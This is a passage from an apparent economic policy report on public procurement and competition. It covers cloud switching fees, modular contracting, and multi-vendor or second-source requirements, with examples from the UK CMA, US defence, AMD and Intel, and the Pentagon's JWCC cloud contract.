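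Providers may now charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. They can still charge customers who use two clouds side by side for the cost of moving data between them.

The law affected prices well before these dates. Google waived exit fees for departing customers worldwide on 11 January 2024, the day the act came into force, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft followed in March. Microsoft told the CMA that it had acted in response to the law. IBM planned to charge EU customers at cost until 2027 but did not plan to offer UK customers the same rate.

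These waivers had a lot of conditions, which the CMA's *Appendix N* sets out:

- All three companies gave customers 60 days to move and required a request in advance.
- Microsoft's offer covered only customers who left its cloud entirely and cancelled every subscription.
- AWS and Google calculated the credit from the data a customer had stored, which paid for moving it once, although a customer running two clouds during a move may need to transfer some of it several times.
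- Support staff largely decided who qualified, and the terms included no way to appeal.

Customers described much longer moves. A large supermarket said its simplest workloads took more than a month to move and its most complex could take over a year. A financial institution estimated that a move would take 12 months and about 1,000 employees. Start-ups could sometimes move in a few weeks. AWS argued that few customers asked for extensions, but the CMA compared the requests with the much smaller number of customers who had qualified for the scheme and concluded that 60 days was probably too short for many.

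### Shares and switching in the UK

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) gives the best public figures on how rarely customers switch providers. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. In basic infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking), Microsoft and AWS each had between 30 and 40 percent of sales across the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had between 5 and 10 percent. Microsoft and AWS alone therefore contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the HHI, so the market is highly concentrated by the US authorities' standard even at the low end.

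The CMA's *Appendix H* found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched completely between AWS, Microsoft and Google each year from 2020 to 2022. This probably undercounts movement between providers, because it excludes customers who moved one service and kept the rest. The data also predate the fee waivers, so they can't show whether the waivers worked.

Market shares in infrastructure have still changed since 2020, with Microsoft gaining and AWS losing. Spending grew by nearly 30 percent a year, which implies that almost two-thirds of 2024's spending did not exist in 2020. Because so few customers switched, most of the change in shares must have come from new customers and from existing customers who expanded at different speeds. Much as in the mail-order sample, a supplier could gain a lot of share without taking many customers from its rivals. A portability rule can affect this growth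 if buyers choose more freely at the start because they know they can leave, but it will not necessarily do so.

Using several clouds is more common than switching, particularly among large customers, but even these customers generally concentrate their spending on one provider. The CMA concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years, and new entrants would have to sink large sums into data centres and equipment.

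A purchasing rule limited to the public sector would reach only a small part of the UK cloud market. According to the CMA's *Appendix K*, public bodies spent over £350 million on cloud hosting through the government's G-Cloud marketplace in 2022/23, perhaps 5 percent or more of UK cloud revenue. If their share were 5 percent and they moved a fifth of it to smaller providers, those providers would gain one percentage point of the market. Private buyers could make a larger difference if they adopted similar rules, since the top 1 percent of customers account for over half of cloud revenue.

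The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding conduct rules. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary changes to their cloud services. Both companies agreed to write free switching into UK contracts, extend the free switching period to at least 180 days and apply it to customers who leave only one service. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for data that moves between clouds in regular use, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

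Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that by October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and started making the connections. The regulator still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another review in spring 2027.

So far, no published evidence from 2026 shows that these changes have led more customers to switch or have shifted market shares. In March the CMA still put AWS and Microsoft at up to 40 percent of UK spending each and said it was not yet clear whether the measures would give customers more choice. It was still collecting evidence in November, when EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reported a questionnaire about how easily developers could change services, with answers due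 on 3 December.

### Whether data is what holds customers

Critics of the fee rules think regulators have targeted the wrong cost. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) cites a report for the European Commission that put one-off transfer costs below 1 percent of a customer's yearly cloud spending. Customers pay far more to reconfigure their systems, run two clouds during the move and buy duplicate software licences. Companies also tend to move slowly and in part, whereas the waivers suit a fast and complete exit.

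The CMA disagrees about the fees, which it found to be a key barrier, particularly for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their spending. Part of the disagreement is about averages, since a fee can be trivial for most customers and serious for a few, and part is about how to count the fees. The CMA's *Appendix M* calculates exit fees both spread over a typical three-year contract and as a single payment, because some customers' budgets can't absorb the cost gradually. A fee equal to 3 percent of a year's spending falls to 1 percent when spread over the contract.

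For the typical large customer, though, the critics seem right that abolishing exit fees would do little to limit prices. Suppose a company spends £10 million a year on its cloud, and leaving would cost it £100,000 to take its data out and £5 million for the rest of the move. Its supplier could charge up to £1.7 million a year extra for three years before the company would save money by leaving. Abolishing the exit fee would lower that limit by about £33,000 a year, or a third of 1 percent of the bill. Toll-free number portability cut prices by about 14 percent because it removed a much larger part of the cost of leaving.

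The objection is weaker against interface rules, which directly target the cost of rework. The CMA found that differences between providers' features and interfaces made it hard for customers to compare, replace or combine services, and that staff often lacked skills that transferred between providers. Common interfaces could reduce both problems, but experience with POSIX suggests that customers will keep using features outside the standard if they are better. When a supplier adds a useful feature, it improves its product but also raises its customers' switching costs, and a rule can't easily separate the two effects.

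Licensing creates another kind of lock-in, which portability rules do little to address. According to the CMA, AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. A company that runs Microsoft's database could have fully portable data and still find it cheaper to stay on Microsoft's cloud. The CMA saw no material progress on this by March 2026 and opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May. In October it proposed giving the company strategic market status in that field, with a final decision due by February 2027, Stanciuc reported.

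The regulators and the critics also differ over discounts for customers who commit to spending a set amount. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, warned in its *Cloud services market study final report* that the structure of these discounts can push customers to put most of their work on one cloud. The CMA later found that rivals could profitably compete against the discounts and that, in their current form, they did not harm competition. Hogg and Bulla worry more about discounts that grow as a customer buys other companies' software through the cloud provider's marketplace, and they warn that AI models could be added to such bundles.

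AI coding agents may do more than any of these rules to reduce the rework involved in switching. The CMA expects them to reduce this engineering effort, which fee waivers don't cover, "at least to a degree". However, the migration agent Microsoft released in November 2025 focuses on moving customers' systems from their own data centres into the cloud. The CMA expects such tools to later help customers move between clouds.

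## Modular contracting

Modular contracting applies when a buyer decides how much work to put into one contract, while portability rules help later, if the buyer wants to leave its supplier. Splitting a large system into parts can attract more bidders for each part, but someone then has to make the parts work together.

### Why smaller contracts attract more bidders

A software firm with £20 million of annual revenue can't safely bid for a £100 million system. At a fixed price, a 10 percent overrun would cost it £10 million, or half a year's revenue. On a £5 million part of the same system, a 10 percent overrun would cost £500,000. Many firms are also good at only one part of such a system.

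To see what extra bidders are worth, suppose that each firm's cost of building the whole system is equally likely to fall anywhere between £80 million and £120 million. The cheapest firm wins and charges just under the second-lowest cost. With n bidders, the average price in millions of pounds is

80 + 40 × 2/(n + 1)

The system costs £100 million with three bidders and £88 million with nine. If splitting it into five equal parts raises the number of bidders for each part from three to nine, the price falls by £12 million. The buyer saves money overall only if joining the parts costs less than that.

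Joining the parts can be expensive. With five parts, up to ten pairs may need to exchange data, and with ten parts, up to 45. A central hub reduces this to one connection per part, but the firm that runs the hub then becomes hard to replace. A single contractor has to fix its system when it fails, but when there are five contractors, each can blame another, and the buyer has to work out who is at fault. The buyer therefore takes on some of the risk that the small bidders avoid.

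### The Clinger-Cohen Act

The US introduced modular contracting in the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996. Agencies apply the act through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide purchasing rulebook. The regulation's section *39.103 Modular contracting* adds better contractor performance to the act's aims, but neither the section nor the act mentions having more suppliers.

The *FAR Overhaul*, which began in 2025, rewrote the federal rule on modular contracting to allow "one or more contracts", so an agency can comply with a single contract if the contractor delivers in usable stages. The Education Department's rule, *Subpart 3417.70—Modular Contracting*, lets officials award later modules without competition if they held a competition for the first one and warned bidders in advance, so a firm that wins a small first contract could end up with the whole system.

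Agencies were slow to adopt even staged delivery. GAO's *Information Technology* (2014) examined 89 investments at five departments. At the time, the president's budget office required projects to deliver working functions every six months. The departments planned to meet that schedule for only 23 of the investments, and to deliver at least once a year for 41, including those 23. The Defense Department planned six-month delivery for one of its 37 investments. Agencies replied that six months was unrealistic for some kinds of system, and GAO agreed that the concern had merit.

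For 2016, agencies reported that 64 percent of their projects would deliver every six months, but GAO found that only about half of those it checked did. A year later, according to GAO's *Information Technology Reform* (2017), agencies' chief information officers certified 62 percent of major software investments as adequately incremental. Only four of 24 agencies had clear policies for that judgement. Officials at 21 agencies described obstacles, including slow internal approvals and procurement delays.

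These reviews measured how often projects delivered something, not how many firms did the work. A single contractor that delivered every six months for ten years would pass. Two decades after the act, no one could tell from GAO's figures whether it had reduced any agency's dependence on its main supplier.

### The UK's limits on large contracts

The UK government set limits that applied more directly to suppliers. In 2011, 18 suppliers did 80 percent of central government's IT work, according to the National Audit Office's *Information and Communications Technology in government* (2011). Many contracts covered a department's entire IT service, so the department's staff and technical knowledge had moved to the supplier. The auditors concluded that this had locked the government in to its suppliers, and that mergers among suppliers had worsened the problem.

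Ministers announced a £100 million limit on IT contracts in December 2010. They turned it into a formal presumption in 2012 and strengthened it in 2014, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *The new caps on Commonwealth IT contracts*, which discusses similar caps that Australia adopted in 2017. Government Digital Service's *Red lines for IT procurement* (2014), a blog post by the UK government's central digital team, explained four limits:

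- no IT contract could exceed £100 million without an exceptional reason
- a company that provided a service could not also manage how that service fitted with the others
- departments could not extend contracts automatically
- new hosting contracts could last no more than two years

The digital team argued that large bundles restrict competition because only a handful of suppliers worldwide could bid for the biggest ones. It separated the integrator's role so that no company would manage its own performance. Departments needed central approval for their technology spending, so officials could enforce these limits by holding up a contract, whereas the Clinger-Cohen Act uses only the word "should".

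The Register's *Central gov spent £6.3bn on IT* (2016) gives suppliers' shares for 2014-15. HP received £1.2 billion, Capgemini £861 million and BT £561 million, together 42 percent of the total. The ten largest suppliers took 65 percent. Their individual amounts imply an HHI between 700 and 800 for central government's IT spending as a whole, below the level US authorities consider moderately concentrated.

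Yet Francis Maude, the minister behind the limits, had some reason to speak of an "oligopoly". The index for the whole government was low because different departments depended on different suppliers, but a department that had outsourced its whole IT service to Capgemini gained little from another department's use of HP. The Office of Fair Trading, then a UK competition regulator, opened an inquiry in 2013 and found that certain firms appeared to hold a large share of contracts in some areas.

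Large firms' share of the government's digital and technology spending fell by less than one percentage point between 2012-13 and 2015-16, to 94 percent, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017). The National Audit Office acknowledged that the underlying data were incomplete. The figures also came too early to judge the 2014 limits, because departments could split up old contracts only as they expired. Some departments extended those contracts instead. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, gave HP three more years on a desktop contract that had already run for 13 years and cost £2.5 billion, according to The Register.

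Small firms made 64 percent of sales by number on the G-Cloud marketplace up to November 2016. Their share by value was 48 percent in the period to March 2018, down eight points, according to Computer Weekly's *Assessing the hyperscale squeeze on G-Cloud's SMEs*. Only about a third of the public sector's cloud purchases went through G-Cloud.

The National Audit Office's *Government's spending with small and medium-sized enterprises* (2016) reported that small firms received 27 percent of spending across all government procurement, not only IT, in 2014-15, above the target of 25 percent. Two years later the share had fallen to 22.5 percent, according to parliamentary evidence that Computer Weekly reported.

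### From integrators to cloud companies

The best-known contract to break up was Aspire, under which HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, paid Capgemini about £700 million a year. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) put the replacement budget at £700 million and HMRC's expected savings at about £200 million a year. On those forecasts, the change would pay for itself in about three and a half years. A parliamentary committee had complained that HMRC accepted the new model without challenging the Cabinet Office's view of the model's effects, according to the UK Parliament's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published*.

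Managing several suppliers takes staff who can integrate their work, and the UK government has had too few of them. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found that purchasing teams sometimes deleted technical requirements from contracts and counted the deletions as savings. Interoperability, which a modular system depends on, is a technical requirement that could be cut in this way.

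HMRC was also the main customer of DataCentred, a small cloud company in Salford. HMRC could change its host easily, as the 2014 limits were meant to allow. In 2017 it left DataCentred to prepare for a move to AWS, and DataCentred went into administration.

This was an extreme case, but spending was shifting in the same direction. Small firms' share of hosting sales fell from about 68 percent in the first ten months of one version of G-Cloud to 20 percent in the first ten months of the next. Microsoft sold £8 million there in 52 months and £23.3 million in the next 18, about eight times as much per month. AWS had sold £2.93 million by December 2016, when it opened its London data centres, and £31.5 million by early 2018.

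A government technology director said that G-Cloud "broke the hegemony of the big system integrators", according to Tech Monitor, which also reported that AWS had displaced large consultancies among the top sellers. Maude later complained, at an event held by AWS competitor UKCloud, that the government had let one hosting vendor dominate. ITPro's *Row breaks out over UK gov's "dependence" on AWS* noted that AWS directly received less than 1 percent of public IT spending. That figure is compatible with Maude's complaint because many of the government's other suppliers run their own software on AWS, so direct payments understate how much the government depends on it.

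Breaking up a contract can lower concentration in one layer of a system and raise it in another. Suppose a department pays one integrator £100 million a year, and the integrator spends £30 million of that on hosting, split evenly among three companies. The department then replaces this contract with five integrators at £14 million each and one cloud company that provides all the hosting for £30 million. The HHI of the department's direct contracts falls from 10,000 to 1,880, but the HHI of the hosting layer rises from 3,333 to 10,000.

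The Next Web (2026) reported that 95 percent of UK public bodies were buying from the largest cloud companies by 2023/24, and that £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion they spent with major technology suppliers went to those companies or their resellers. The £9.9 billion figure may overstate cloud spending, because resellers such as Capgemini also sell other services.

HMRC has since signed a ten-year, £473 million contract with AWS, nearly five times the 2014 limit on value and five times the old maximum term for hosting. Capgemini and Fujitsu, the main Aspire suppliers, were still HMRC's two largest technology suppliers in the year that Computer Weekly examined. Some critics think HMRC is exchanging one kind of lock-in for another. They include Nicky Stewart, UKCloud's former commercial director, who now advises the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group.

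The contract limits probably did not cause the cloud companies' rise, which happened in many countries without such limits. If Capgemini had kept the whole of Aspire, it might well have rented computing from AWS itself. But the limits did little to prevent the rise, because a cap on each contract's value doesn't stop one company from winning hundreds of contracts below the cap.

### Medicaid claims systems

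In the United States, Medicaid gave the federal government a stronger way to enforce modular buying. States run this health insurance programme for people on low incomes and buy the computer systems that pay its doctors and hospitals. The federal government covers up to 90 percent of the cost of building these systems and 75 percent of the cost of running them. In 2011 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, made modular design a condition of these higher rates. In December 2015 it tightened the condition by requiring open interfaces between modules, and began certifying modules separately.

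The usual federal share of Medicaid's administrative costs is 50 percent. A state that built a $100 million system outside the rules could therefore lose $40 million, a far stronger incentive than the Clinger-Cohen Act gave federal agencies. However, the same funding makes states less careful about the cost of joining the modules. If a state pays an integrator an extra $20 million at the higher 90 percent rate, the federal government covers $18 million.

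In 2016, CMS advised states to hire a system integrator and to guard against conflicts of interest if the integrator also wanted to sell modules. A state that once managed one main contractor now has to run several competitions, coordinate schedules and settle disputes between vendors. There seems to be no published national total of these costs.

There also seems to be no consistent count of vendors and their shares before and after the rule, so its effect on supplier concentration is unknown. Specialist firms could now bid for parts such as pharmacy claims, fraud detection or data analysis. But some established contractors that did the core work of processing claims combined. Unisys sold its Medicaid business to the insurer Molina in 2010, and DXC, which had absorbed HP's services arm, bought that business in 2018. In 2020, the investment firm Veritas Capital bought DXC's state health business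 and renamed it Gainwell.

Gainwell thus took over the claims work of two formerly separate contractors while states were splitting up their systems. The federal condition concerns how a state designs its system, so a state can satisfy it and still buy several modules from the same vendor. No state's purchasing rules could have stopped the vendors from merging, because competition law governs mergers.

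### What a module would be in an AI system

US agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). An agency that wants an AI assistant for its caseworkers could divide the purchase into five parts.

| Module | What it does | What makes it hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stores and searches the agency's records | Access settings and export formats |
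| Hosting | Runs the model on the supplier's computers | Only the developer and its chosen cloud companies can host a closed model |
| Agent software | Breaks a task into steps and connects the model to other programs | It may work best with one developer's models |
| Evaluation | Tests the answers on the agency's own cases | Little, if the agency owns the tests |
| Model | Produces the answers | Prompts need rewriting and the whole system needs retesting |

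Common standards already make it easier to connect some separately purchased components. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to data and other software, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. An agency that uses it can change its model without rebuilding every connection. But developers also train models to work with their own agent software, so an agency that buys the model and agent software separately may get worse results than one that buys them together.

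Evaluation is probably the best part to keep separate. The UK's rule against a company managing its own performance applies here, since a developer that tests its own model for a customer has an interest in the result. If the agency owns a good set of test cases, it can also try a rival's model in days, which makes switching easier. The UK's experience suggests watching the hosting layer too, because ten small firms could win contracts to build AI applications and all run them on the same cloud.

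The model itself is hard to split into separate contracts because training adjusts its billions or trillions of parameters together, and each skill depends on parameters that also serve other skills. An agency can't buy legal reasoning from one developer and translation from another and combine them in one model, because each model represents information in its own way. Some models contain parts called experts, only a few of which are active at a time, but the developer trains them together, and they don't correspond to subjects that a buyer could order separately.

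An agency can divide AI work among suppliers without splitting up a model. It can send legal questions to one developer's model and translation to another's. GSA's shared AI platform makes this easier by offering agencies several developers' models. An agency can also hire a small firm to fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning to train it further on the agency's own examples. The adjustments work only with that model, so the agency must pay for the tuning again if it switches to another.

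Neither approach lowers the cost of becoming a frontier developer. A small software firm can bid for a £5 million module because it needs to build only that module, but an AI developer needs a complete model before it can sell £5 million worth of answers. If a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, it costs that much whether the government offers one $100 million contract or twenty $5 million contracts.

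## Multi-vendor requirements and second sources

An agency that could split its work between two developers' models may still give all of it to one. Requiring it to use both guarantees revenue for a developer that would otherwise have lost the contract, which portability and smaller contracts cannot do. Defence departments have bought missiles, engines and chips this way for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what a second supplier costs and how long it tends to survive.

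### What a second supplier costs

In a split award, the buyer asks two suppliers to each quote prices for the whole order and for parts of it. It can then pick the cheapest combination, or a more expensive one if it wants both suppliers to stay in business. One supplier can often make the whole order more cheaply, because it needs only one production line and gains experience faster. A buyer who splits the order gives up those savings to keep a second supplier available next year.

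Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009), in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*, published every bid from three yearly orders for a US missile. Contractor A designed the missile, and Contractor B received the technology from A. When the bidding began, B had made only about 15 percent as many missiles as A. Prices are in millions of 2005 dollars.

| Year | Cheapest bid for the whole order | Price paid for the split | Extra cost | A's share |
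|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403.92 (from A) | 500.04 | 96.12 | 86.3% |
| 2 | 480.33 (from A) | 547.56 | 67.23 | 66% |
| 3 | 381.51 (from B) | 427.95 | 46.44 | 42.9% |

Over three years, the Pentagon paid about $210 million, or 17 percent, more than the cheapest single-supplier bids. Supplier concentration for this missile fell from about 7,640 to about 5,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), and by the third year the newcomer bid less than the original designer for the whole order.

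The price per missile also fell by more than a third, after adjusting for the first order, which was about a quarter smaller than the others. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since missiles usually get cheaper as their makers gain experience. The 17 percent is also an uncertain measure of what the second supplier cost. Without B, A might have charged far more for the whole order, but both firms may have raised their bids because they knew the Pentagon wanted to keep both.

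Procurement officials worried that contractors were gaming split awards. A supplier that would rather share an order than compete for all of it can bid high on the whole order, so that splitting it becomes the buyer's best option. The industry calls this bidding to lose. In Anton and colleagues' model, if suppliers know that the buyer values having two of them at $10 million, each can add $10 million to its price for a share, so the split costs $20 million more. A binding multi-vendor requirement makes this worse, because the buyer can no longer threaten to give one firm the whole order. Setting a maximum price for each share in advance restores some of the pressure on prices.

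Splitting an order can still cost the buyer less. In one example from the same model, each supplier makes half the order for less than half the cost of making all of it, perhaps because a full order would strain its factory. The buyer then pays 1.58 on average, against 1.67 if one firm must win everything. Earlier, Anton and Yao had found in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (1989) that split awards could be both collusive and cost-efficient, and that a buyer might prefer them because of how they affect suppliers' earlier investment. Either supplier can veto a split by asking too much for its part, as they noted in *Coordination in split award auctions* (1992), so both have reason to settle on the same price even without a secret meeting.

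In *Second Sourcing*, Riordan and Sappington (1989) modelled multi-stage defence procurement and concluded that a second source often has limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single source. One reason to doubt the value of second sourcing is that a firm that expects to hand its design to a competitor has less to gain from making the design good.

The evidence from missile procurement is more favorable to second sources, but only for some products. Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, found no apparent savings for simple missiles. For the average complex missile, a second source lowered unit costs by the seventh year, though Lyon left open whether the savings covered the cost of transferring the technology. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, accounted for the Pentagon's non-random selection of missiles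 for dual sourcing and found significant savings overall.

Keeping a second source going has been harder. Letts, McGinn and Beutel (2023), in *Back to the Future*, list the usual obstacles: testing and qualifying a new producer is expensive, orders are small or unpredictable, and know-how is hard to transfer. In the 1980s, the Air Force and Navy split yearly orders for several missiles, but tighter budgets and quality problems later made the practice less common. By the time they wrote, 98 percent of the lower-tier suppliers to the US munitions industry were single or sole sources.

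### Why a seller might want a rival

Some sellers have arranged second sources for their own products. Suppose a chip is worth $100 per machine to a computer maker, and designing the machine around that chip costs $50 per machine. Once the computer maker has spent the $50, the chip's only seller can charge almost $100. A computer maker that expects this won't adopt the chip, and the seller earns nothing. If the seller licenses another firm to make the chip and competition holds the price at $40, the computer maker gains $10 per machine and adopts it.

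Farrell and Gallini (1988) argue in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* that a seller can gain by inviting a competitor when setup costs are large. When setup costs are small, the seller can usually earn as much without competition, for instance by discounting the first chips. The seller also has less reason to want a rival once customers have committed.

*An Efficiency Explanation for Why Firms Second* (Dick, 1992) offers another reason for second sourcing that doesn't depend on the buyer insisting on it. Chipmakers that are unsure of demand can pool their factories to run out of stock less often, and data from the semiconductor industry fit this explanation. So the fact that a chip had a second source doesn't prove that a purchasing rule created it.

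### Chips and rockets for the government

The US military did require at least two firms to make any early integrated circuit, or chip, that it bought, according to the think tank Employ America. Suppliers also had to exchange technical details so that one firm's chip would work in place of another's. Letts and colleagues report that the policy is credited with making it easier for firms to enter the industry and with spreading new techniques in the 1960s and 1970s.

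The government had unusual power over this market. According to Bown and Wang (2024), military and space programmes bought about half of US integrated-circuit output in the early 1960s. A small firm that won some of those orders had a reason to build a factory, and the exchange of know-how gave it a product to make there. Private demand then surged, partly because of pocket calculators, and the government's purchases mattered less.

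Nobody knows how much of the industry's early variety came from the second-source rule. The government also paid for research and the training of engineers, which Mowery treats as central to the industry's development. A chip factory cost far less then than it does now, so an order the Pentagon could easily afford might cover much of a new entrant's investment.

Space launch is a more recent market in which the government is the main customer. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in 2006 as United Launch Alliance (ULA), leaving the US government with one seller until SpaceX qualified to compete. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) models this market, assuming that each launch makes a firm's next one cheaper and more reliable. In the model, two competing firms tend to bid too cautiously for launches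 that would give them experience. A government that thinks ahead can correct this by giving weight to the experience a firm would gain from each purchase.

In the model, SpaceX's entry brought the government large gains and doubled the probability that ULA would want to develop a cheaper rocket. But the 2006 merger was also beneficial in the model, because lessons from launching each of the two older rockets could be applied to the other. A second supplier is worth less when dividing the work means that each supplier learns only from its own share.

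Besides filling government orders, SpaceX gained much of its experience by launching its own Starlink satellites. Orders also helped ULA, but the government directly funded part of the sunk cost of its new rocket as well, committing about $1.2 billion by 2018 towards a development cost of around $8 billion.

### IBM, Intel and AMD

The best-known second source in computing came from a private buyer. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with a processor from Intel, then a much smaller company. By the usual account, IBM insisted on a second source because it would not depend on one firm for a part it couldn't replace. In 1982 Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) signed a ten-year agreement to exchange technology, and AMD began making Intel-designed x86 processors.

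IBM's requirement worked as long as IBM controlled the market for these machines. Other firms, including Harris and Siemens, also made early x86 chips under licence, though none became a lasting rival in PC processors. When Intel launched its 386 processor in 1985, it kept the design to itself. By then, other companies were selling PCs that ran the same software as IBM's, and one of them, Compaq, released a 386 machine before IBM did. Computer makers and their customers were already committed to x86, so Intel no longer needed to reassure them with a second source.

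AMD went to arbitration in 1987, meanwhile worked out how to copy the 386, and began selling its own version in 1991. The arbitrator granted AMD rights to Intel's technology in 1992, the California Supreme Court upheld that award in 1994, and the companies settled their remaining disputes in 1995. AMD got into the business because of IBM's rule but stayed in it through litigation and reverse engineering.

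AMD's share has swung widely since then. McAfee (2006), in *Improving Federal Procurement*, put its 2004 share at 33 percent of processors in US consumer desktops, 13 percent in consumer laptops and 6.5 percent in servers worldwide. By 2006 AMD had about a quarter of x86 server chips, by units. That share fell below 1 percent by 2017 and recovered to more than a quarter by late 2025, when AMD also had about a third of desktop chips.

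Even in the best-known success of second sourcing, the market remained highly concentrated, and for several years the server market was close to a monopoly. With two firms, the HHI is about 6,000 when the smaller one has a 28 percent share, and it was about 9,800 when that share was 1 percent.

AMD needed a good deal besides its licence:

- It needed designs of its own. It bought a small chip designer, NexGen, in 1996 to get a competitive one, and a new design in 2017 started its recovery.
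- It needed factories it couldn't afford. In 2009 it spun off its plants into a company that Abu Dhabi's government financed, and it later turned to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips for many firms.
- It needed Intel to stumble, which Intel did when its own new manufacturing process ran years late.
- It needed access to customers. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle their disputes, including claims that Intel had used rebates to keep computer makers from buying AMD's chips.

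Customers could also switch easily, because AMD's chips ran the same software as Intel's. Two closed AI models from different developers don't offer that.

The x86 design also limits competition. Its owners decide who may make compatible chips, and no third firm has become a serious supplier. Much of the new pressure on Intel and AMD comes from processors with a different design, such as those Apple has used in its computers since 2020 and those Amazon makes for its own cloud.

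### Brand names in government computer orders

Federal agencies could have supported AMD by not asking for Intel by name. US purchasing rules discourage brand-name specifications, but McAfee found that they were common. He and his staff reviewed about 2,500 federal requests for computer equipment from July 2003 to March 2005. Of the relevant requests in 2004, 69 percent specified a brand-name processor or its equivalent. One notice, for 244 desktop computers, required an Intel Pentium 4 and ruled out substitutes. A few requests named AMD instead. The Air Force's main purchasing programme accepted only Intel processors until 2005.

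McAfee, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, disclosed that AMD had asked him to do the study but did not say whether it paid him. AMD had an interest in the answer, so the calculation deserves a close look.

McAfee estimated that agencies bought about 1.88 million computers in 2004 and applied the 69 percent figure to get 1.3 million machines. If AMD had won the same share of these as it had in the wider market, it would have supplied processors for about 357,000. He then multiplied that number by the gap between the two firms' average prices, which was $41 for a desktop chip ($115 against $74). This gave a total saving of $16.9 million a year.

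The study's headline figures of $281 million and $563 million are what that yearly saving is worth if it lasts forever, discounted at 6 and 3 percent respectively. The yearly saving is about 0.6 percent of the $2.7 billion that agencies spent on these computers. The estimate may be too high, because AMD's average chip was perhaps not as good as Intel's, or too low, because it leaves out any discount Intel would have offered to keep the business.

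The effect on the market would have been much smaller still, because computer makers sold around 180 million PCs worldwide in 2004, and 357,000 extra AMD machines would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to AMD's share. In an April 2005 memorandum, the president's budget office told agencies to specify performance instead of brands. The memorandum can explain very little of the steep rise in AMD's server share over the following year, because AMD had introduced a strong server chip in 2003 and private buyers were choosing it too.

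### From one Pentagon cloud supplier to four

In 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that it planned to give to a single company. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* recounts the legal challenges that followed its choice of Microsoft in October 2019. The Department of Defense cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and announced a multi-vendor replacement, though it initially thought only Microsoft and AWS could meet its needs. In December 2022 it signed up Google and Oracle as well, Lopez (2022) reported in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*.

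The replacement contract, known as JWCC, has a ceiling of $9 billion. The Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*, and at that point declined to say how it had divided the work. Military offices buy through task orders, which are individual purchases under the main contract. A commercial tracker, Sweetspot's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, gives the split among all four:

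| Supplier | Money committed | Share | Task orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 |

These shares give an HHI of about 3,900, compared with 10,000 for a single JEDI supplier and 2,500 for an even four-way split. By September 2026 the total had passed $1 billion, and the shares were similar. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) put AWS at 55 percent, Microsoft at 28 percent, and Oracle and Google together at 17 percent.

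The published figures differ. HigherGov's *HC105023D0005*, another tracker's page, showed $791.9 million committed to AWS in August 2026, but Washington Technology reported $564 million a month later. If the higher figure is right and the other vendors' totals are unchanged, AWS has about 63 percent of the total committed.

The Pentagon did avoid committing its whole cloud to Microsoft, and the Navy has placed orders with all four companies, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. But having four companies under contract doesn't ensure that all four compete for each order. When the Army placed a $69.5 million order with Microsoft in December 2024, it received one bid, according to HigherGov's *HC105023D0003*. An office whose software already runs on one company's cloud has little reason to want offers from the others.

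The next version of the contract, which went out for bids in September 2026, keeps the large cloud companies together in a part worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. A separate contract will cover other suppliers and reserve a tier for small businesses and newer technology firms. The Pentagon doesn't expect to award it until the third quarter of 2027.

### Several contracts or even spending

JWCC is a clear case of a buyer that has several suppliers under contract but spends most of its money with one or two. Buyers can write stricter rules than this. As Chaturvedi, Katok and Beil (2018) explain, a sourcing rule may set a minimum number of suppliers, or limit the least and most business that any one of them can receive. For a buyer with four suppliers, the choice makes a large difference to how concentrated its spending can become:

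- If the rule only requires four contracts, nearly all the money can still go to one firm, so the HHI can approach 10,000.
- If each firm must get at least 10 percent, the most lopsided split is 70, 10, 10 and 10, for an HHI of 5,200.
- If no firm may get more than 40 percent, the most lopsided split is 40, 40 and 20, with nothing for the fourth firm, and the HHI is 3,600.

A floor on each supplier's share keeps the weakest one selling to the buyer, while a cap limits the strongest. Both cost the buyer money when it has good reasons to prefer one supplier, and both guarantee suppliers some of the work even if they lose, which encourages them to bid high.

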